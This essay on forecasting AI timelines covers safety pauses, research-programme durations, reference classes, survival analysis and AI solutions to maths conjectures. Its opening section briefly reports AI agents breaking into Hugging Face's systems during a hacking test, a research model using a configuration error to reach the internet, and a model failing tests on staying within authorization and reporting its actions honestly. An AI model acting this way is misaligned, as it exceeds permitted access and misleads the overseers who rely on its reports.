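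OpenAI said in 2023 that it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent about six months making it safer. It released the model in March 2023, about seven months after training ended. For OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, outside experts spent about six weeks, from early August to mid-September, probing early versions for risks. Those six weeks cover only the outside testing, so they don't show that safety work as a whole got shorter. The testers also worked with versions from different stages of training. When testing and training overlap, any delay measured from the end of training depends on which version counts as the trained model.

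In 2026 safety problems began to delay training itself. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI used the time to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

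OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days. The company had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, after finding that the model might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

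A second pause followed that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed 11 days after pausing.

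A pause can delay work by more or less than its own length. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work while it held back the larger runs, which made the delay shorter than the pause. But on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended, many tasks involving Astra were still waiting for the company to move them to more secure systems. Some slowdowns are permanent. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors, so work that consists mostly of running models will take about 20% longer if a laboratory has no spare chips.

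OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including some on honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

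Whether the cancellation counts as a delay or a failure depends on the milestone. If the milestone is "an improved Astra is on sale", OpenAI was 17 to 47 days late, because the original date could have been any day in October. If it is "GPT-6.1 Astra is on sale", OpenAI never reached it, just as some curriculum teams never finished their textbooks.

These delays all happened at one company within about four months, which is too little evidence to estimate how often safety work will interrupt training. Laboratories may also have delayed other models without telling anyone. Still, pauses of 11 and 14 days matter a great deal for a forecast of the next release, since only 75 days passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They hardly affect a ten-year forecast, unless they become much longer or more frequent.

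The stages in the table below can overlap, so adding up the rows would overstate how long a whole project takes.

| Stage | Duration | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company project, start to deployment | 4 to 6 months for about half of teams | Weak: a survey by Comet, which sells to such teams |
| Research project, start to first submission | 16 to 28 months in one case | Very weak: no systematic dataset found |
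| Third review to decision | Median 45 days; over 72 days for one paper in ten | Strong, but for one journal only (Robertson) |
| Preprint to journal publication | 5.3 months on average | Weak: a few cosmology papers in one journal |
| Reproducing a published method | Median 54 days and mean 219 days for successes; over a third of attempts fail | Moderate: good records, but of one person (Raff) |
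| Main training run of a leading model | About 3 to 9 months, growing 1.4 times a year | Moderate: estimates for 38 models (Epoch AI), with few recent lengths public |
| End of training to release | About 7 months for GPT-4 | Weak: one case, and later models blur the starting point |
| Pause in training for safety reasons | 11 and 14 days | Clear durations, but only two cases at one company |
| Replacing a cancelled release | 17 to 47 days after the planned date | Very weak: one case with an uncertain planned date |

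## How long research programmes take to reach a named goal

A research programme continues until it reaches its goal or loses its funding, so nobody can set its end date in advance, as a developer can for a training run. Programmes that lose funding before reaching their goal are easy to forget, but a useful list of past durations has to include them.

The table covers nine programmes in AI and robotics. Each duration runs from when a dedicated team or contest started, or when the goal became law, to when somebody first reached it.

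| Programme | Goal | Start | First success | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, IBM | Beat the world chess champion in a match | Late 1989 | 11 May 1997 | About 7.5 years |
| Grand Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA | A driverless vehicle finishes a desert course of over 130 miles | 22 February 2003 | 8 October 2005 | 2.6 years |
| Waymo, Google's driverless-car company | Rides for the general public with nobody at the wheel | 2009 | 8 October 2020 | About 11 years |
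| US ground combat vehicles | A third of them unmanned by 2015 | 2000 | Missed | Over 15 years |
| Fifth Generation project, Japan | A new kind of computer that reasons with stored knowledge | April 1982 | Prototypes by 1992; wider hopes unmet when it closed in March 1993 | About 10 years, or over 11 |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind | Beat a top Go player | About 2014 | March 2016 | About 2 years |
| OpenAI Five, OpenAI | Beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 | November 2016 | April 2019 | 2.4 years |
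| AlphaFold, DeepMind | Predict the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments | 2016 | November 2020 | About 4.5 years |
| Cyc, led by Douglas Lenat | Give a computer common sense by writing down what people know | 1984 | Not reached | Over 40 years |

The dates in the last four rows are the ones usually given and are less exact than the others.

Six programmes clearly succeeded, and their median duration is (2.6 + 4.5) / 2 ≈ 3.6 years. The other three are the combat vehicles, Cyc and, if we judge it by its wider aims, the Fifth Generation project. Each ran for more than 7.5 years without success, so all three fall above the median even though they have no finishing date. The median of all nine is the fifth case, Deep Blue, at 7.5 years. Leaving out the failures would roughly halve the estimate. Counting the Fifth Generation project as a ten-year success doesn't change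 the overall median.

The time a programme takes also depends on the kind of goal. The four programmes that took less than five years all aimed to win a contest with fixed rules and a clear score (AlphaFold's was CASP, a regular competition in predicting protein structures). The programmes that took more than ten years had to produce something people would use, or something nobody knew how to score.

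### How the rules changed the date in chess

Deep Blue began as a side project. Murray Campbell told Scientific American that he and several others at Carnegie Mellon University had built a strong chess machine on a "shoestring budget" before IBM hired a group of them in late 1989. *Deep Blue System Overview*, which Hsu, Campbell and Hoane wrote while the outcome was still open, called a computer of world championship level one of the oldest grand challenges in computer science. So the goal, at least, wasn't made up afterwards to fit the result.

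In computer chess, small changes in the definition of the goal moved the date it was reached by up to 20 years. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game, where each player has five minutes for all the moves. The first win at normal tournament speed came in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match in 1997. A forecast that "a computer will beat a grandmaster" could have been counted as correct in 1977.

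A match is harder for a program to win than a single game because the human can learn during it. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, a player of similar strength who knew how to exploit computers' usual weaknesses. In February 1996 Deep Blue was level with the champion, Garry Kasparov, after four games, but he then found its weak points and won the last two. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the changes they made before the rematch. They designed a new chip, more than doubled the number of chips, and spent most of their time on the part of the system that evaluates positions. This took 15 months, and Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. After four games in 1996, a forecaster might have thought the research programme was two games from its goal, but it still had a sixth of its total duration to go.

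As with Go, the length of the programme depends on where you start counting. Hsu's first machine, ChipTest, dates from 1986, 11 years before the win. The mathematician Claude Shannon presented his paper on computer chess in 1949, 48 years before the win. The table counts from IBM's start, when full-time work began.

### From a desert race to a taxi

According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the contest for driverless vehicles officially started on 22 February 2003 with a conference for competitors. DARPA received 106 applications, and 15 vehicles qualified for the race on 13 March 2004. The vehicle that went farthest got stuck after 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course, about 5% of the way, and several never left the start area.

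The second race took place on 8 October 2005, according to the timeline in DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. This time five vehicles finished, and the fastest, from Stanford University, took 6 hours and 53 minutes (DARPA, 2014). The new course was 132 miles long, shorter than the distance DARPA had set in 2003, so no team ever completed the original distance. In 2007, six of 11 teams completed a course in a mock city with moving traffic.

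The technology took many more years to reach the public. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, took what Waymo calls the world's first self-driving ride on public roads. Waymo began a trial with selected passengers in Phoenix in 2017. On 8 October 2020, 15 years after the second desert race, it opened its driverless service there to the general public (Waymo 2020). In the months before the opening, only 5% to 10% of its rides had been fully driverless.

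Waymo therefore took about 6 years to reach Mahan's ride, 11 to open to the public, and 17 to reach 14 cities. It reached the 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Somebody forecasting the effect on taxi drivers would need the 17-year figure, since a service in one city hardly affects drivers in other cities.

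Military driving did much worse against its target. In 2000 the US Congress set the goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The law's wording in *Congressional Mandate* covers "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so vehicles driven by remote control would have counted. Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, said the Army would fall well short because the target had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army also cancelled its Autonomous Navigation System, a package of sensors and software that would have let ground robots partly drive themselves, as Congress's auditors discuss in GAO's *Cancellation of the Army’s Autonomous Navigation System* (2012).

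Anyone who looks up how long driverless vehicles took will find Waymo much more easily than the Army's navigation system. The two are closely related, and a reference class that includes only Waymo will make the field look more reliable than it was.

### A programme that ended on schedule

Japan's Fifth Generation project is harder to classify. According to *Aim of the Project*, an account from the project's archive, its researchers wanted to combine stored knowledge, logical inference and many processors working in parallel, and they planned to build a prototype by the end of the project. They built one, and the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's society for information processing, lists five models, including one with 512 processors. The museum puts the project's cost at about ¥54 billion over 11 years.

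People outside the project had expected much more. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) thought that the public had mistaken a long-range vision for the project's final targets. He judged its economic impact so far to be "probably close to zero", which would make it a total failure by an economist's standard, but he rejected that standard because basic research takes many years to affect the economy. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was less defensive. He explained the criticism by saying that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals" (*New York Times*, June 1992, reproduced on a San José State University page).

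Bibel has a fair point about basic research, but a forecaster can't get a finishing date from the claim that it may prove useful later. It is safer to record both results, a prototype after about ten years and no wider success after 11.

The ten years are also weaker evidence of the work's difficulty than Deep Blue's 7.5 years are, because the Japanese government had planned for about a decade from the start. A programme with a fixed term tends to deliver whatever it has when the term ends, so its duration mostly reflects its budget. If it hasn't reached the goal by then, it belongs in the list as an unfinished case.

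### Davidson's eleven advances

All of these programmes aimed at something smaller than AGI. For a closer match in ambition, Davidson looks at ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or technical field is explicitly trying to develop. He gives 11 examples, with a median of 75 years. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes the examples and gives a mean of 78 years.

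The supplement has ten entries, but the one on DNA contains two finishing dates. Counting both of them, and ending the nuclear entry with the atom bomb, gives 11 durations:

| Advance | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the strong nuclear force, to the atom bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| DNA's role unknown, to understanding how it relates to RNA and proteins | 1927–1957 | 30 |
| Folk remedies for infection, to most of today's classes of antibiotic | 1900–1962 | 62 |
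| No powered flight, to the moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| Before the discovery of the electron, to the standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| First list of chemical elements, to the periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
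| DNA's role unknown, to rapid sequencing and gene editing | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| First solar panel, to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| First commercial steam engine, to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

The 11 durations total 860 years, with a mean of about 78 years and a median of 75. Both averages match Davidson's figures.

Four of the 11 periods (computers, electrification, solar panels and steam) measure adoption, from a working technology or its first use to widespread use. Their mean is 434 / 4 ≈ 109 years, while the mean of the other seven is 426 / 7 ≈ 61 years. A forecast of when AGI will first exist should rely on those seven, but a forecast of when it will do most of the world's work might use all 11.

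The starting dates are also set early. Nobody in 1895 was trying to write down the standard model, because physicists didn't yet know about most of the forces and particles in it. So several of the examples aren't really things that a field was "explicitly trying" to build. Changing an end date can alter the result just as easily. Ending the flight entry with the Wright brothers' 1903 flight would cut it from 69 years to three.

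Davidson admits a more serious problem, which is that he picked these examples because they had succeeded. Many failed attempts are missing, and the search for AGI could turn out to be more like them. Suppose that for each of the 11 successes there was one equally ambitious effort that will never succeed. The median of the 22 cases would then fall between the eleventh, which took 148 years, and the twelfth, which never finishes. It would therefore be at least 148 years, about twice Davidson's figure. With only five failures, there would be 16 cases, and the median would be halfway between the eighth and ninth, (82 + 93) / 2 ≈ 88 years. Nobody knows the real number of failures, because no one has listed the ambitious goals that scientists have pursued and failed to reach.

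Davidson gives two reasons why the bias may be smaller than it looks. First, a field would probably not keep up a serious effort for decades if the idea were hopeless. Second, most experts think AGI is feasible, which was presumably less true of many ideas that failed. The second reason seems stronger to methodical forecasters, since expert opinion at least concerns AGI itself. Cyc is an obvious counterexample to the first, because people worked on it for decades. Davidson relies little on either reason, and he cuts his cautious estimate of the yearly chance of success by two-thirds because of the bias.

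He calls the list an "intuition pump" and uses it mainly to argue that nobody should put the chance of AGI within a century of effort close to zero. The list can support this argument, since a single success in a comparable field shows that such successes happen. It is much weaker evidence for the specific figure of 75 years.

### How long benchmarks last

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and its lifetime is the time from its launch until the best systems get nearly everything right. Recent lifetimes have been very short. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the best score rose from about 4% to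 95% in 18 months.

The first FrontierMath score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in a large share of FrontierMath's problems. A system can't get full marks when the answer key has mistakes, so some of the rise may come from the corrections. But dropping seven problems and fixing some others can't explain most of a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

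Two cases are a small reference class, and they have the same bias as Davidson's list, since people write about benchmarks when systems beat them. The first version of ARC-AGI came out in 2019, and for five years the best systems remained far from a perfect score. With it included, benchmark lifetimes would range from a little over one year to more than five.

Research on a problem starts before a benchmark for it is launched. People had been working on mathematical reasoning for decades before July 2025, and test designers try to pick problems that are just out of reach. A benchmark's lifetime therefore covers only the last part of a longer effort, as do the two years between DeepMind starting work on Go and beating Lee Sedol.

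The DARPA race is a useful comparison because it was also a benchmark, with a fixed course and a clear result. The best vehicle covered 5% of the distance at first, and 19 months later the best vehicle finished, which is close to the pace of the two recent tests. It took another 15 years before the public could ride in a driverless taxi. Products like Waymo's take longer because their goals are broader.

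A system that scores 97.6% on a benchmark still fails about one problem in 42, which hardly matters in a test. But Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If 2.4% of those rides had failed, there would have been about 37,000 failures that month in that state alone.

The problems in a benchmark stay fixed, whereas streets change, and Kasparov changed how he played. A product also has to pay for itself. Hubbard notes that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, a problem no driving test would have revealed.

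A gap of 15 years is probably too long for most AI software, because it doesn't need a fleet of cars and its mistakes often do no physical harm. A company can start selling a model within weeks of a good test result. But customers may then take years to trust it with work that nobody checks, so a forecaster can't use the lifetime of a benchmark to estimate when that will happen.

### Which list to use

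Suppose someone asks how long it will take, from the start of a serious effort, to build an AI system that can run a month-long research project without help. The midpoint of the two benchmark lifetimes gives an estimate of 16 months, the median for the programmes gives 7.5 years, and the median for Davidson's advances gives 75 years. The longest estimate is more than 50 times the shortest, and none of them is based on facts about the system itself.

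All three classes are defensible. An outside panel could turn the goal into a fixed test, which would make it similar to a benchmark. A single company is pursuing the goal with a large budget, as IBM did with chess. And if the system could replace researchers, it might belong with steam and electricity. Kahneman and Tversky had the same difficulty choosing a reference class for their novel.

Davidson's answer is to use several classes at once. The forecaster lists the ones that might be relevant, works out what each implies, and gives each a weight according to how similar it is to the new case. He applies this to AGI with four classes:

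| Davidson's class | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Most informative, despite the bias towards successes |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Somewhat informative, but there are very few examples |
| Ambitious technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Weakly informative in practice |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Least informative, though the data are the best |

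The 2020 class works as a check on the others. If a method gives AGI a good chance of arriving in the next ten years, it should give similar chances to other ambitious technologies that people are working on now. Those chances might add up to several expected revolutions in a decade, which would be a reason to distrust the method.

Davidson's ratings also show why one reference class is rarely enough, because the class with the best data resembles AGI least and there is no proper data for the one that resembles it most. He hopes that several weak arguments together can narrow the range when none could alone.

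The weights are still a matter of judgment, and they can matter a great deal. Take the chance of success within ten years. Both benchmarks fell within that time, as did five of the nine programmes (56%) and none of the 11 advances. Three invented forecasters could combine these shares as follows:

| Forecaster | Weight on benchmarks | Weight on programmes | Weight on large advances | Chance within ten years |
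|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.56 ≈ 72% |
| Undecided | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.56 ≈ 48% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.56 ≈ 24% |

These are raw shares of short lists, and no successes in 11 cases doesn't mean that success is impossible. Forecasters who each used only their favourite class would have given answers anywhere from 0% to 100%. When they weight the classes instead, the optimist and the sceptic are 48 points apart, and they can see that they disagree about how much building an AI researcher is like passing a test.

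Critics of the outside view object that anyone can find a class that suits them. Some forecasters call this "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with a new one. Weighting the classes doesn't solve the problem, since someone who wants an early date can add a second class of quick successes or define a word like "ambitious" to exclude the slow cases. Davidson concedes that his choices are subjective and says he picked his four classes partly because he could get some kind of number out of them. He thinks a reasonable person's figures could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon.

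Averaging also can't cancel an error that all the classes share. Davidson's advances and the two benchmarks are lists of successes, and even the nine programmes are ones that people remember. If failures are missing from every class, the weighted forecast will be too early whatever the weights.

The objection is strongest against a forecaster who picks the reference class after seeing the durations. It is much weaker if the forecaster first writes down a rule for which cases to include, then looks up every case that fits, including failures, and publishes the result for each class as well as the weighted result. Readers who disagree with the weights can then use their own.

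A forecaster can also test the reference classes on an old question. On the day of the second desert race in October 2005, somebody might have asked when the public would be able to ride in a driverless car. The race's goal had taken 2.6 years to reach from the official start, which would have suggested 2008. A class of large advances like Davidson's would have suggested about 2080. Five of the nine programmes had started by then. Two had succeeded, in 2.6 and 7.5 years, and three had not, so the median would be at least 7.5 years, which meant 2013 at the earliest. The actual answer was 2020, so the first two forecasts were badly wrong. The list that included failures gave a vaguer forecast, but one consistent with the answer.

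## Turning past durations into probabilities

In the driverless-car example, the list that included failures gave only a lower limit for the median. Forecasters usually want to know more, such as the chance that a programme that has run for six years will succeed within the next three. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, calculates such chances from both finished and unfinished cases.

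### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

In a hypothetical example, three of five research programmes reached their goals, after 3, 5 and 9 years. The other two were still running when the data were collected, one after 6 years and the other after 12.

The forecaster orders the cases by length. For each year in which a programme finished, the forecaster divides the number of programmes that didn't finish by the number under observation just before, which gives the share that got past that year. Multiplying these shares together gives the *surviving share*, the proportion of programmes still without success. An unfinished case doesn't lower the surviving share, but it isn't counted after its record ends.

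| Year | What happens | Under observation just before | Share that gets past | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One finishes | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | One finishes | 4 | 3/4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 6 | Data end for one that is still running | 3 | 3/3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | One finishes | 2 | 1/2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 12 | Data end for the last one, still running | 1 | 1/1 | 0.3 |

The median is the first year in which the surviving share is half or less, which here is year 9. The three finished programmes alone have a median of 5 years, so leaving out the other two would nearly halve the estimate.

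From the same table, the programme that has run for six years has an estimated 50% chance of success within the next three, because 0.3 / 0.6 = 50% of programmes still without success after year 6 are also without it after year 9. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five cases. By the usual formula (Greenwood's), the last surviving share of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.24, so the true share could be close to zero or well over half. The data don't show what happens after year 12.

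The method assumes that the unfinished cases have the same prospects as the others that lasted as long. That is reasonable if they are unfinished only because they started later. It is wrong if a funder stopped a programme because it was going badly, as may have happened with the US Army's navigation system. A cancelled programme that will never reach its goal should stay in the count of unfinished programmes. If the six-year case is such a programme, three programmes are still in the count before year 9, and the surviving share falls to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 instead of 0.3.

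### What to expect from a programme that is late

A forecaster has to assume some shape for the hazard rate to forecast beyond the data or to smooth a short list of past durations. The choice greatly affects the forecast for a late programme, though it hardly matters for a new one. The three curves in the next table all have a median of 4 years.

| Hazard rate | Curve | Chance of success in year 1 | Chance in year 9, after 8 years without success | Median further wait after 8 years |
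|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential | 16% | 16% | 4 years |
| Rising | Weibull, with shape 2 | 4% | 52% | 11 months |
| Falling | Log-normal, with a spread of 1.5 | 18% | 9% | 9.7 years |

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the share of cases still unfinished after t years is exp(−λt), and half the cases finish within ln 2 / λ years, the *half-life*. Past failure doesn't change the odds, so a programme that is four years late has the same prospects as a new one. This model suits work in which each year is a fresh attempt with about the same chance of success.

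A rising rate suits work that builds towards a known end, such as designing a chip. A manager who says a late project "must be nearly done" is assuming a rising rate, often without noticing.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. The hazard rate rises briefly and then keeps falling, so the longer a programme has run, the longer it probably still has to go. Raff's reproduction times look log-normal, with a mean four times the median.

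The yearly rate at which problems are solved often falls because easy and hard problems are mixed together. Suppose that 50 problems each have a 10% chance of being solved in any year and another 50 each have a 1% chance. In the first year, people solve 5.5% of them on average. After 20 years, about 6 easy and 41 hard ones remain, and the yearly rate is 2.2%, although no individual problem has become harder.

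### Mathematical conjectures

The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 study for the research group AI Impacts. Bergal wanted to estimate how long open theoretical problems in AI might take to solve, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. In 2014 the group had collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020 and calculated a Kaplan–Meier curve.

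An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. The hazard rate is therefore ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170 a year. This gives a probability of 6% over ten years and 45% over a century.

The list is biased in both directions. People are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes the half-life look too short. (Davidson's 11 advances have the same problem.) People also remember conjectures for being hard, which makes the half-life look too long. Few of the conjectures provide evidence about the far end of the curve, and the fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a surviving share of zero.

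A good exponential fit also doesn't show that each conjecture has a constant chance of being solved each year. Conjectures differ in difficulty, and the easier ones tend to be solved first, so the rate should fall with age. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians offset this, in which case the constant rate is partly a coincidence and could end when the amount of effort changes.

### Which AI results hold up

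In late 2025, AI systems began to settle open math problems, including many of the hundreds posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists Erdős's problems on a website, which had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Bergal's rate was too low for these problems even before AI contributed much. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 of them from open to solved. At the 1-in-170 rate, only about 7 of the roughly 700 open problems would have been solved in those 20 months. Some of the 111 had old solutions that people had only just rediscovered, and others were probably easy once the site drew attention to them.

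Some early AI successes were also rediscoveries. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. On Christmas Day, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price claimed to have solved problem 333. Within hours somebody pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

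Their next claim, a solution to problem 728 in January 2026, has held up. GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, a second AI tool checked its logic, and nobody has found an earlier proof. But the two people behind the claim had chosen the problems and learned to present them to the model as easier than they were (Quanta Magazine covers both claims).

In May a Google DeepMind team said that its agent had autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reviewed the claim in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found that the nine formal statements belonged to seven problems. Four of these were clearly resolved, two were still open, and the status of the other depended on how to read the word "density".

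OpenAI's result of 20 May was much more important. One of its internal models disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Nine mathematicians vouched for the proof in a companion paper, and a later project translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The original paper listed only OpenAI as its author, and Adamczewski and Bloom say a general weakness of such announcements is that they leave the role of human guidance unclear.

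### A conjecture from 1939

The Jacobian conjecture is easier to check than any of these. It concerns maps that move the points of a space using only sums and products of their coordinates. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or flattens the space around each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this number is the same nonzero value everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. Several well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

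On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) confirms by direct computation that the determinant is −2 everywhere. It also lists three points that the map sends to the same point, so the map has no inverse. Readers can check two of them by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an x or a y is zero, leaving (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

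Alpöge works for the company that sells the model, but this hardly matters when anyone can verify the counterexample. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, has since built others in every dimension above two. We know less about how much Alpöge helped. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) describes only a request to Claude during a football final, after a friend had brought up the problem. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, arguing that machines can easily try a great many polynomials. The conjecture is still false, but his point limits what the result shows about AI's ability to write proofs.

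This counts as two cases in a list of durations. The general conjecture lasted 87 years. The two-dimensional version dates from 1884 and was still open in November 2026, so it is an unfinished case of 142 years. Neither duration is surprising at Bergal's rate, which implies that people resolve 40% of conjectures within 87 years. So we can't tell from a single famous success whether the rate has changed.

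### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most results came from one prompt to one agent, so human help seems to have been slight.

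The checking is far from complete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Forecasters need that list too, because it contains the unfinished cases.

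Even a Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true, so somebody still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. The website Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions in late November, but some were for questions that people had translated wrongly (Tom's Guide, *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*).

The biggest and least certain claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, Alpöge said in November that he had used AI to prove it, and researchers have verified the proof. Until specialists publish their check, the hypothesis should stay in the data as an unfinished case.

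### Two out of 68 on a fixed budget

Epoch AI and Bloom tried to remove most of these doubts by choosing the problems first. Bloom picked 68 statements that were open in August 2026, each interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time and no human guidance or internet access. It had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

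GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. With so few successes, Astra's true rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. The score may also understate its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. The original unit distance proof is 18 pages long, and its Lean version has 1.2 million lines.

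Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, and it solved three more problems. One of them, which Erdős first posed in 1931, may have been his oldest open problem. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the main test.

The repeated attempts show that the problems differ greatly in difficulty for the same model. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. If every attempt had the same chance of success, its 14 successes would almost certainly have been spread over more than five problems. So for a given model, the hazard rate falls quickly, because the model solves the problems it can do in its first attempts.

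Stronger models and more effort can raise the rate again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. At Bergal's rate, the expected number of solutions over three months is 68 × 0.25 × 0.0059 ≈ 0.1. Even one would have been unlikely, so the old constant rate no longer applies to these problems.

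### When the rate itself is changing

A forecaster who suspects such a change should estimate a new rate, counting only the successes since the change and only the time each problem has been open since then. If the change happened in 2026, the first 87 years of a conjecture from 1939 count only toward the old rate.

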